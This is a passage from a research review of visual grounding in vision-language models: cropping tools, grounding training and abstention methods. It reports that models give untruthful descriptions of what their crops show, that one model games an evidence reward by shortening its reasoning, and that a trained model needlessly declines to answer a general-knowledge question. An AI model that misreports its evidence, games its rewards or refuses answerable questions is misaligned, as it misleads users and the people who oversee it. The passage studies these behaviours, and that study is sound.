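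CodeV's result shows that rewarding a model for cropping the right place doesn't ensure that it uses what the crop shows. During training, another model checked each crop and rewarded CodeV if the crop contained something relevant to the question. The checking model's input did not include what CodeV wrote about the crop. For a question about a cart, CodeV could therefore earn the full reward by cropping the cart, even if it then wrote that no cart was visible and answered from the whole photograph.

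The finding is hard to reconcile with Hou and colleagues' view that CodeV relies on its crops. They may have reached a different conclusion partly because they counted any change in its reasoning, and a model can word its denial differently for every crop without ever judging correctly whether the cart is there. Zhao and colleagues also found that CodeV often zooms in again after a crop that misses the target. This is weak evidence of careful checking, because CodeV also rejects most of the crops that show the target.

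### The full photograph is still there

A model can still answer well after receiving a wrong crop, because it still has the full photograph. A careful person who asked for an enlargement of the cart and got one of a wall would go back to the photograph. On this reading, DeepEyes's stable accuracy is a strength.

There is good evidence that models can usually answer from the original photograph without cropping it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, DeepEyes answered 81.8% of V\* questions correctly with the cropping tool and 83.8% without it. Across DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV, the tool raised accuracy on V\* and HR-Bench by at most 3.0 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. If correct crops don't improve a model's accuracy, replacing them with wrong ones should do little harm to it.

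Unlike a careful person, DeepEyes never zoomed in again when its first crop showed the wrong region. Annotators found that in 90.9% of these cases it continued as if the target were in the crop. Even if DeepEyes was drawing on the original photograph, a reader would think the crop had confirmed the answer.

DeepEyes often answered before it requested a crop. Asked "What is the color of the cart?", it wrote that the cart was green, chose the option "green", and only then requested a crop. Zhao and colleagues found that it inferred an answer before seeing the crop on 88.0% of V\* questions, and its final answer matched the early one in 95.2% of those cases. The order of steps in a trajectory can therefore be misleading, since a crop that comes before the final answer may still come after the model has inferred that answer. The rate of early answers was only 21.8% for Pixel-Reasoner and 8.2%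 for CodeV, so their untruthful descriptions must have some other cause.

Masking the cart in the original photograph, so that it is visible only in the crop, would show whether a model can use the crop when it has to. None of the three studies did this.

### Training questions that do not need a crop

Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the training questions. If a model can tell from the full photograph that the cart is green, it gets the reward for a correct answer whether it reads the crop correctly, misreads it or ignores it, so training does not favour attempts that read it correctly. As the model gets better at seeing small things in the full photograph, the crop matters for even fewer questions.

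To see how this develops, they repeated DeepEyes's training with its published code and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V\* *without* the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, although it used the tool throughout training. By the end, its accuracy with the tool was 85.5%, only 2.2 points higher. The model also claimed to see the target in more of the crops that didn't contain it, rising from 51.7% of them to 100%.

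These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the two trends could have separate causes within the same training run. A better test is to change the questions and see whether the model starts describing its crops truthfully.

### Rewarding better crops

Rewarding CodeV for relevant crops improved its choice of where to crop. Hou and colleagues first trained the model on 333,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, a larger one for the correct answer and a smaller one for the average relevance of the crops. The judge also gave lower scores to large, cluttered crops in which the target was hard to see. On V\*, CodeV gave a correct answer with at least one relevant crop on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes and 34.1% for Pixel-Reasoner. Both CodeV and DeepEyes had an accuracy of 84.8%.

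The improvement partly reflects the choice of measure, since the reward and the test both depend on whether a crop contains something relevant. In a smaller sample, human annotators working with Zhao and colleagues looked only at first crops and found the target in 67.5% of CodeV's and 66.3% of DeepEyes's. Larger pictures also remain difficult. On HR-Bench 8K, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly but produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop for only 13.3% of all questions.

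Liu and colleagues reward crops that are sufficient and as small as possible. A second VLM sees only the crops and tries to answer the question. If it succeeds, the crops count as sufficient, and the model earns an extra reward that grows as they get smaller:

extra reward = 0.5 × sufficient × (average crop size / this attempt's crop size)

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and size is the total for all the crops in an attempt, measured in image tokens, the units in which the model receives a picture. Suppose four attempts at the cart question use crops of 300, 400, 500 and 800 tokens, which average 500. The smallest crop cuts off the cart, so the second VLM cannot answer and the attempt earns nothing extra. The 400-token crop earns 0.5 × 500/400, or 0.63, and the 800-token crop earns 0.31. Without the size term, the model learned to "crop" the entire picture, typically twice per question, which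 was sufficient but useless as evidence.

Liu and colleagues set out to improve Pixel-Reasoner with a method that needs no annotated boxes. On V\*, the method's crops were sufficient for 75.9% of questions, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner and 59.4% for DeepEyes. Its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner and 89.0% for DeepEyes. Human annotators judged its crops sufficient for 93.9% of questions about a single object, but for only 38.2% of questions about how two objects relate.

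The answers' dependence on the crops improved much less. Swapping in wrong crops lowered the new model's accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points, or seven questions, compared with two questions for DeepEyes. But mistakes in the text still lowered the new model's accuracy by 17.8 points. Its crops usually contain enough information to answer the question, but most of its correct answers do not depend on them.

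### Choosing questions where the crop helps

Instead of rewarding the crops, Zhao and colleagues changed the questions. They used other models to find small objects in large pictures and write about 13,000 questions about them, each with a correct crop. Before using a question, they had the model in training answer it several times with the picture alone, and several times with the correct crop added. They kept the question only if the crop raised accuracy by a set margin:

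accuracy(picture and correct crop) − accuracy(picture alone) ≥ δ

If the model gets the cart's colour right in three of eight tries with the picture and seven of eight with the crop, the gain is 0.5. If it gets seven of eight right both ways, the gain is zero and the question is dropped, because the model could answer it without the crop. The check runs throughout training because the model may need a crop to answer a question at the start but not later. About 23% of the questions checked passed.

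The check works only if the model's accuracy with the picture alone is a fair measure of what it can see. A model that always zooms may get worse at answering directly, and so appear to need the crop when it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a small reward for answering correctly without the tool, given only on questions the model already answers reliably. They also hid the evidence in some pictures, so that the right response was to say the question could not be answered.

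The model was first trained on 1,000 worked examples. After each crop, the reasoning describes what the crop shows and whether the target is fully visible, partly visible or missing. In some examples, the first crop misses the target and is then corrected.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, did well in the audit of descriptions, as the table above shows. The tool also became useful, as FaithTwI answered 77.3% of HR-Bench 8K questions correctly with it and 71.5% without it. The following table shows the results when Zhao and colleagues left out parts of the method. The first two columns of figures come from V\* and the last from HR-Bench 8K.

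| Version | Claims to see the target in crops without it (%) | Denies seeing it in crops that show it (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2 | 8.7 | 77.3 |
| No reward for answering without the tool | 4.9 | 9.8 | 74.8 |
| Neither that reward nor question selection | 7.4 | 8.9 | 71.9 |
| No unanswerable questions | 3.7 | 13.3 | 74.6 |
| No worked examples | 96.3 | 0.0 | 73.3 |

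Question selection and its accompanying reward help accuracy, but the worked examples account for most of the improvement in truthfulness. Without them, the model claimed to see the target about as often as DeepEyes, even though it had trained on questions where the crop helped. This counts against the idea that easy questions are the main cause of untruthful descriptions. The examples also train the model to state whether the target is visible, which is the behaviour the audit measures.

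The table may understate how much the questions matter. Zhao and colleagues wrote all of them to require close inspection, so even the version without selection was trained on harder questions than DeepEyes was. They did not report how truthful a model would be if it were trained on the worked examples and then on ordinary questions.

FaithTwI still inferred an answer before seeing the crop on 20.4% of V\* questions. When its own first crop missed the target, it zoomed in again but then wrongly declared the question unanswerable in 48.5% of a small number of cases. The audit covers only the first response after a crop, so it doesn't measure how often the final answer depends on what the crop shows. The tool's 5.8-point benefit on HR-Bench 8K suggests that some final answers do depend on the crop, but most of the questions FaithTwI gets right with the tool are probably ones it could also answer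 without it.

### Better evidence does not always mean better answers

Liu and colleagues compared the relevance and sufficiency of crops with accuracy across several models and types of question, and found no consistent relation. On V\*, their own model had the best crops and the highest accuracy. On HR-Bench 4K, its crops were sufficient more often than DeepEyes's (51.4% against 44.1%), but it answered fewer questions correctly (72.4% against 76.3%). High accuracy therefore does not show that a model's crops are good, and improving the crops does not necessarily raise accuracy. These are comparisons between models, so a bad crop could still indicate that an individual answer is unreliable.

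A similar pattern appears in models that reason about a picture in text without making crops. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, separate the sentences that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, and have Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet check the descriptions. They call a description unfaithful if the picture contradicts it or doesn't show what it mentions, so their measure concerns hallucination rather than dependence:

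unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful descriptive sentences / all descriptive sentences

The same paper also tests correcting the reasoning as the model writes it. A second model looks for the first unfaithful description, such as a mention of a dog that isn't there, and the original model rewrites that sentence and continues from there. This method was tested on MMVP, a benchmark of visual perception, with a 7B model called ThinkLite-VL. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, the unfaithful perception rate fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%.

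## Effects of grounding training on accuracy and hallucination

Training models to crop images better did not reliably improve their answers. Developers have also trained models to attend to the right region of the image, write out its coordinates, or give answers that depend on it. They hope this will make answers more accurate, especially on unfamiliar questions, and reduce hallucination.

Almost any extra training can raise accuracy, so comparing a model before and after grounding training cannot show whether the grounding helped. A fair test needs at least three versions of the same model, all trained on the same questions with the same amount of computation. The first learns from correct answers alone, the second also learns from the right image regions, and the third gets the same regional training with wrong or random regions. If the second version beats the first but not the third,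 the extra training helped, but using the right regions did not. Researchers often leave out the third version, although an early case showed how much it matters.

### Training models towards human-marked regions

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced VQA-CP, which rearranges existing VQA datasets so that the usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport ...?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. This difference is meant to expose models that guess from the wording of the question. All the existing models tested did much worse on VQA-CP than on the original data.

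If models fail because they ignore the image, training them to rely on the right part of it should help. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Taking a HINT* (2019) with UpDn, a 2018 model that divides an image into detected objects. For about 6% of the training questions, they used human attention maps from VQA-HAT, a dataset made by having people sharpen blurred pictures. They measured each object's importance to people by comparing the map's brightness inside and outside the object's box. They measured its importance to the model by the gradient of the correct answer's score, which estimates how sensitive the score is to that object.

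HINT penalises the model when the two rankings disagree:

loss = sum of |difference in model importance| over wrongly ordered pairs + λ × answer loss

Suppose the question is whether a batter hit the ball. People rank the bat above the crowd, but the model gives the bat an importance of 0.1 and the crowd 0.4, so that pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The second term, weighted by λ, trains the model to answer correctly.

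HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same penalty to UpDn's attention weights instead of its gradients gave an accuracy of 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later parts of the network may not use what the model attends to. When they masked objects one at a time, the changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with attention.

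*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced a related method, SCR, that did slightly better, with a published accuracy of 49.5% on VQA-CP. SCR divides regions into influential and non-influential ones instead of ranking them all. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one, and also if the region that matters most to the correct answer matters even more to a wrong answer.

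### Similar gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, added the missing control. They retrained HINT and SCR with the human importance scores reversed, which taught the models to rely on irrelevant regions. They also tried random scores, both fixed and redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP and on VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

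| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP (%) | SCR, VQA-CP (%) | HINT, VQAv2 (%) | SCR, VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human-marked | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, models trained on the wrong image regions were about as accurate as those trained on the right ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The two versions also succeeded or failed together on about 90% of the questions.

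Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation: the extra penalty stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80% of yes/no questions in training but only 20% in the test. A model that always answers "yes" gets 20% of the test questions right. If a penalty makes the model answer at random instead, it gets 50% right without having learned anything about images. On a test with the same balance as the training data, that change would lower its accuracy from 80% to 50%.

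The results fit this explanation. HINT and SCR lowered UpDn's accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions from 84.0% to 73.9% and 75.9%, respectively, and both also did worse than UpDn on VQAv2. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement on VQAv2, but they continued training on all its questions, including those without human maps. In their results, most of HINT's gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on questions about numbers and rose by only 2.9 points on all other questions.

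As a further check, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, about the same as HINT and SCR.

Training on human-marked regions slightly improved grounding but did not measurably improve accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region that most influenced each correct answer was among the three most relevant regions. It was for 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's, both higher than when the models were trained on irrelevant or random regions.

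### When grounding should help

A test can reward better grounding only if models need grounding to pass it. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that models can pass VQA-CP and similar tests without it. They argue that answering correctly without a shortcut requires both grounding and reasoning. A model may find the right apple but misjudge its colour, so better grounding may not raise accuracy. Accuracy can also rise without better grounding if shortcuts work.

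On an ideal benchmark, every correct answer would pass FPVG, which removes relevant and irrelevant objects in turn. On VQA-CP, about 72% of UpDn's correct answers failed it. VQA-CP changes the usual answers between training and testing, which made one kind of guess less successful, but many other kinds evidently still worked.

Reich and Schultz therefore built a stricter test, GQA-AUG, from GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object. Their models receive each image as a list of objects described in words. If the answer is "cat", Reich and Schultz change the cat's entry to "dog" or another animal and keep the question the same. A model that answers from the question or the rest of the scene will usually be wrong.

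UpDn got only 16.3% of these altered questions right, while VLR, which follows explicit rules, got 81.2%. Reich and Schultz then retrained UpDn with Infusion, which corrects the object lists used in training so that they always contain the information needed for the answer. Accuracy on the altered questions rose to 64.4%, and 61.4% of all answers were both correct and well grounded. On the unaltered versions, accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%.

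Infusion addresses object detector errors, which HINT and SCR could not. If the detector misses a cat or labels it a dog, training the model to rely on that object teaches it nothing useful. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that grounding methods can be much more effective when the relevant information is present in training and testing.

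This is evidence against the suggestion that grounding is useless, but it doesn't support the original claims about HINT and SCR. GQA-AUG favours Infusion because the altered objects in the test are always labelled correctly, as they are in Infusion's training data, so some of the 48-point gain may come from learning to rely on the labels. In ordinary use, where labels contain mistakes and many questions can be guessed, the benefit is likely to be closer to the 1.6-point gain on unaltered questions.

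### Grounding and hallucination

Grounding training might still reduce hallucination, since a model that has to locate each object should be less likely to mention one that isn't there. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) tested this by training VLMs with and without two grounding tasks. In one task, the model draws a box around what a phrase such as "the man on the left" describes, or describes what is in a given box. In the other, it writes a caption with coordinates next to each object it mentions.

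Each VLM used one of three language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one VLM had a second version with a different module for connecting the image encoder. All the VLMs were trained on captions and yes/no questions, and some were also trained on one or both grounding tasks. These tasks added hundreds of thousands of examples, which if anything should have given those versions an advantage.

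Earlier claims that grounding reduces hallucination relied mainly on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Geigle and colleagues object that answering such questions differs from deciding what to mention in a caption. A model might correctly deny that there is a dog in a picture of a park, yet mention one when describing it. They also point out that POPE uses pictures from MSCOCO, a photograph collection used to train most VLMs. They therefore tested both yes/no questions and free captions, and added pictures from another collection, Objects365.

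The table shows results on Objects365 before and after adding both grounding tasks. The yes/no questions are about objects outside MSCOCO's 80 categories. The absent objects are chosen at random in the easier set, while in the harder set they are things that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last column shows what share of the objects mentioned in captions were not in the picture.

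| Language model | Easier yes/no questions, correct (%) | Harder yes/no questions, correct (%) | Invented objects in captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 78.5 → 67.6 | 58.2 → 61.3 | 14.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3 | 79.1 → 77.0 | 66.4 → 68.3 | 13.0 → 12.3 |
| Vicuna | 78.8 → 77.9 | 64.1 → 65.8 | 12.4 → 12.6 |
| Vicuna, other connector | 76.6 → 71.9 | 57.8 → 60.3 | 15.8 → 16.7 |

All four models got worse on the easier questions and better on the harder ones. A model that became more likely to answer "no" would show the same pattern, because it would reject more of the plausible but absent objects and also more of the objects that are present. Someone who looked only at the harder questions could mistake this for less hallucination. In the captions, the share of invented objects fell for two models and rose for the other two. Geigle and colleagues conclude that grounding training has little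 to no effect.

The models had learned to locate objects. Adding the caption task to the box-drawing task raised Vicuna's success at locating described objects from 61.9% to 73.7% on one benchmark. But the share of invented objects in its captions barely changed, from 12.9% to 12.6% on Objects365 and from 3.4% to 3.6% on MSCOCO.

Geigle and colleagues then prompted the trained models to include boxes in their captions. This reduced the share of hallucinated objects on Objects365 by up to 2.4 percentage points, but the captions also covered fewer of the objects in the picture. Some examples show why a box is a weak safeguard against hallucination. A version of Vicuna trained on both grounding tasks hallucinated a woman and drew a box for her. In another picture, it drew an accurate box around a rhino but labeled it an elephant.

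These experiments used small models and less training data than many developers use, and Geigle and colleagues say a benefit could appear at a larger scale. The captions were also short, averaging about ten words. The papers on two newer methods, Faithful-MR1 and Evidence-RL (both described below), measure hallucination with questions such as those in HallusionBench, so their results cannot show whether a model invents fewer objects when it writes freely.

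### Learning to state the evidence

Wang and colleagues recently trained TreeVGR, the model they tested on TreeBench, to write box coordinates as it reasons. They trained it in two stages, the second of which used reinforcement learning to reward boxes that matched the annotated objects and discourage extra ones.

TreeVGR draws better boxes and answers more accurately than DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner on TreeBench, but this comparison doesn't show that the boxes caused the higher accuracy, because the models were trained on different questions as well as with different rewards. TreeVGR's reward also doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the boxes, since a model could learn to draw better boxes and, separately, to give better answers.

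Another approach uses worked examples. *VG-CoT* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generated 13,826 of them without human annotators. Object detectors and text-reading software first marked up each image. GPT-4o then received the image, the marks, the question and the correct answer, and wrote step-by-step reasoning that cited the coordinates. Another detector located any further objects mentioned in the reasoning.

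Lim and colleagues trained four models on these examples and tested them on 1,800 others produced in the same way. Accuracy rose for all four. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 48.7% to 62.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 68.5% to 73.6%. These gains can't be attributed to grounding, because no model was trained on the same questions and reasoning without the coordinates. The models may have benefited from GPT-4o's reasoning or from practice on similar questions.

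On some tasks, training improved the written reasoning more than the answers. On questions about text in images, GPT-4o's rating of LLaVA-1.5-7B's reasoning rose from 63.8 to 86.4 out of 100, while accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 43.0%. GPT-4o also wrote the training examples, so it may have given higher ratings to reasoning that resembled its own. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, highly rated reasoning became a poorer sign of a correct answer, with 69.7% of such responses correct before training and 66.2% afterwards.

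### Attending to the evidence and using it

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) separates the effect of the training examples from that of the regions more carefully. Its method has two stages. In the first, a special marker precedes the model's reasoning, and training steers the marker's attention towards boxes that Gemini 3 Flash drew around the relevant evidence. If *s* is the share of attention that falls inside the boxes, the loss is:

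loss = −0.8 log *s* − 0.2 log(1 − *s*)

This is lowest when *s* is 0.8, so the model learns to direct most but not all of the marker's attention to the evidence.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model to attend to the image when it generates words that depend on it. The method masks the boxed evidence and finds the words in the model's response whose predicted probabilities change most. A correct response earns an extra reward if the model's attention to the image is more than twice as high for those words as for the rest.

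The paper reports average scores on seven benchmarks, mostly mathematical problems with diagrams, for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that add one element at a time.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 47.9 |
| Worked examples, then that reward | 48.6 |
| Same, with attention steered to the boxes | 49.2 |
| Same, with the extra reward for using the evidence | 51.3 |

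More than half of the 5.8-point total gain came from ordinary training. Steering attention added only 0.6 points with the same data, and the extra reward added 2.1. The 2.1-point gain is reasonable evidence that something in the extra reward helps, although this stage also uses more computation because the model processes a masked image for every response. Neither stage had a control with wrong boxes, so regularisation could explain both gains. On HallusionBench, the full method scored 69.8%, compared with 69.3% for training with only the reward for correct answers.

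According to the paper, accuracy depends more on using visual facts than on perceiving them. Gemini 3 Flash checked 788 responses to geometry and other problems for key facts, such as the size of a labelled angle. Faithful-MR1 stated fewer of these facts correctly than the untrained model (61.3% against 65.2%), but used a larger share of those it stated (66.7% against 63.3%). Multiplying these rates gives the share of facts both stated and used, which was about 41% before and after training. Accuracy still rose from 26.5% to 45.1%, so most of the improvement must have another source, such as better reasoning from the facts the model used.

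### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a dependence test into the reward. For each answer the model gives in training, the method hides an object that probably contains the evidence, using a box from MSCOCO's existing annotations. It also hides three other regions of the same size, one at a time. To hide a region, it replaces the image encoder's output there with the average of the output nearby, which is less disruptive than a black rectangle. It then measures how much each change reduces the model's support for its answer:

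drop = log *p*(answer, whole image) − log *p*(answer, region hidden)

The margin *m* compares the drop for the evidence with the drops for the other regions:

*m* = tanh((evidence drop − mean of other drops) / standard deviation of other drops)

reward = correctness × ½(1 + tanh(*m* / 0.2)) + 0.1 × *m*

Suppose a model correctly counts the coins on a table, and hiding the other three regions produces drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If hiding the coins produces a drop of 0.9, *m* is close to 1 and the answer receives its full reward. If the drop is 0.2, hiding the coins has no more effect than hiding the average region, so *m* is 0 and the reward is halved. If the drop is 0.1, the reward is almost zero. A wrong answer receives little reward whatever the drop, because the last term is small.

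A controlled comparison of rewards used the same model (Qwen3.5-9B), the same 15,314 training examples and the same number of training steps for each reward. The table gives scores on five of the nine benchmarks and the average across all nine.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting) | 80.8 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
| VLMsAreBlind (simple perception) | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
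| HallusionBench (hallucination) | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| FREAK (fine-grained hallucination) | 10.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of all nine | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

Nearly all of Evidence-RL's 27-point improvement on VLMsAreBlind also appeared in the control, which was trained without the evidence reward. On HallusionBench, the control achieved about a third of Evidence-RL's improvement and finished 20 points behind it.

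Evidence-RL's average advantage of 12.6 points over the control is harder to interpret because the control got worse at some tasks. The control's score on MMMU fell by 30 points while Evidence-RL's rose by more than 9, and this benchmark accounts for more than a third of the average gap. Training on simple questions about objects should not make a model forget that much about university subjects, so the control may have stopped reasoning properly or giving answers in the expected format. The evidence reward might have helped mainly by preventing this. Evidence-RL still leads by an average of 9.2 points without MMMU, but preventing similar failures could have contributed to its lead on other benchmarks too.

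Training a control model on random regions would help settle this, as it did for HINT. The paper tests random boxes only on the reward signal. The average margin was 0.268 with the annotated objects and 0.015 with random boxes, so the reward does distinguish between them, but this doesn't show that a model trained with random boxes would do worse.

The gains also vary between models. Evidence-RL raised the average score over the untrained model by 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 21 points lower on HallusionBench than the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so some of its improvement may come from fixing a problem with how it answered.

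A variant of the method shows that models can game an evidence reward. When the reward applied to the whole reasoning text instead of the final answer, the model shortened its reasoning on counting questions to an average of 3.6 words or word fragments, compared with 49.3 for the standard method. When asked how many beds a picture showed, it wrote only "The beds" before its answer. Naming the object was enough to make the text depend strongly on the image. This variant earned a higher reward in training than the standard method but improved the benchmark average slightly less.

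Users do not always want a model to rely more on the image. In one benchmark, some questions came with a blank picture. One of them asked whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The model chose 20 tons before Evidence-RL training, but afterwards it replied that it could not tell from the image. That caution would be useful if the question were about a particular truck, but general knowledge was enough to answer this one.

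### Evidence supplied by someone else

All these methods require the model to find or use the right region itself. If the model is given the region, it has less to search and cannot choose the wrong place. McGinness (2026) measured the effect of this in *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks*, using handwritten answers from the 2025 Australian Physics Olympiad. The question asked which force makes a walking person speed up and slow down, and a correct answer had to mention friction. Eight open models with 4 to 72 billion active parameters marked 126 students' answers, either from the full double-page scan or from a crop around the answer.

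The answer was always in nearly the same place, so the researchers could crop every scan automatically. Cropping raised average agreement with human markers from 73% to 84%, or from 73% to 82% when the models had to reason step by step. It also more than halved the text and image data the models had to process. Llama 4 Scout improved most when answering without step-by-step reasoning, from 66% to 90%, while the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, stayed at 94%.

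The models had no extra training, so the gain must come from the change in their input. It is larger than the gains from the cropping tool in DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV, which were at most 3 percentage points. Those models had to choose their own crops and kept the full photograph, whereas the marking models received a correctly placed crop without distracting content.

Supplying a crop suits the marking task unusually well because a single handwritten word contains everything needed for the decision. But the models Teja and colleagues tested did worse when they received only the parts of a scene sufficient to answer the question, especially when the question was about relations between objects. A crop is therefore most likely to help when the answer lies entirely inside it and someone already knows where to look.

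## Using visual evidence to detect wrong answers

Visual evidence could help identify wrong answers even where it does little to improve accuracy, if poor evidence accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. A system could then answer when its evidence is good and abstain (decline to answer) when its evidence is weak.

Two numbers describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system has ten answers, each with a confidence score:

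| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

If the system gives all ten answers, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 30%. If it gives only those scoring at least 0.60, its coverage is 70% and its risk is one in seven, or 14%. A user who tolerates a risk of at most 10% gets only three answers, because any threshold low enough to allow more would include the wrong answer that scored 0.80.

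AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the right answer scores higher in 16 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.76. A system can therefore have a fairly good AUROC but very low coverage when the user wants few mistakes.

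### What a model's confidence reveals

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, found that the best VQA models of the time were over 70% accurate on VQAv2. But when the models used the probability of their top answer to decide which questions to answer, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of them while keeping the error rate on those answers to 1%. Adding a small network, trained to predict from the model's internal data whether an answer was right, raised the share of questions answered from 6.8% to 15.6% at the same error rate.

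The same paper introduced a score called Effective Reliability, which gives up to one point for a right answer, subtracts a penalty for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the system in the example averages 0.4 if it answers everything and 0.5 if it uses the 0.60 threshold. With a penalty of 10, it averages −0.4 with that threshold and 0.3 if it gives only its top three answers.

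*Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReCoVERR, an early method that collects more visual evidence before abstaining. When the VLM's confidence is low, a language model asks it follow-up questions. In one case, the VLM was unsure that a floor had tiles of two colours, but it confidently described the tiles as red and white, which supported its first answer. ReCoVERR increased the share of questions that models answered by up to about 20 percentage points. But it didn't guarantee that risk would stay within a chosen limit. On the A-OKVQA benchmark, risk exceeded a 10% limit with every model and reached 14.3% with one.

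Confidence also depends only partly on how much visual evidence a model receives. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos. A confidence threshold lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, while the model still answered 63.7% of the questions. When the model received 6 frames of each video instead of up to 18, its median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognise when it lacks evidence. That may be too strong. With fewer frames, the same threshold still kept the error rate at about 9% by accepting only 53.7% of the answers, so the model's confidence must have dropped on some of the harder questions.

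### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tests most directly whether the quality of visual evidence helps detect wrong answers. One model answers a question after cropping the image. A smaller model then takes the question, the reasoning, the crops and the answer, and separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant region, and whether the crops support the answer. The system abstains if the weighted sum of the scores is too low.

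Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the smaller model on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, one of the cropping models in the audits described earlier. The table shows how different combinations of the scores performed on questions like those used in training and on five unfamiliar benchmarks. Each figure is the average coverage across seven risk limits from 1% to 30%.

| Scores used | Familiar questions (%) | Unfamiliar questions (%) |
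|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 26.7 | 24.1 |
| Location | 3.0 | 17.3 |
| Support | 9.1 | 21.4 |
| Correctness and location | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| All three | 26.6 | 27.0 |

Location alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Adding it to a judgement of the answer itself raises coverage by about 3 points on unfamiliar questions but does not help on familiar ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that a model trained only on correctness learns patterns specific to its training questions, such as associating certain confident phrases with correct answers. They suggest that a crop of the wrong object, by contrast, indicates a likely error on any benchmark. Pixel-Reasoner's crops can help detect errors in this way even though its answers rarely depend on them.

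The method also worked on answers by OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro without further training. At a risk of 5% on V\*, coverage for o3 rose from zero with the correctness score alone to 23.1% with all three scores. Blind people's questions from VizWiz were much harder. Even at a risk of 20%, the system could give only 11.7% of o3's answers and 8.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

These figures measure how well the scores rank answers, but a real system has to set its threshold before it receives the questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested this with o3, using a threshold chosen on other data and a penalty of two points for each wrong answer. Using the evidence scores raised the average result from 6.6 to 12.2 out of 100.

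### Looking again before abstaining

Good average results do not tell a user how many mistakes to expect. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, developed a method that limits the error rate with a statistical guarantee. Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA) checks one claim at a time, such as "there is a cup in the picture":

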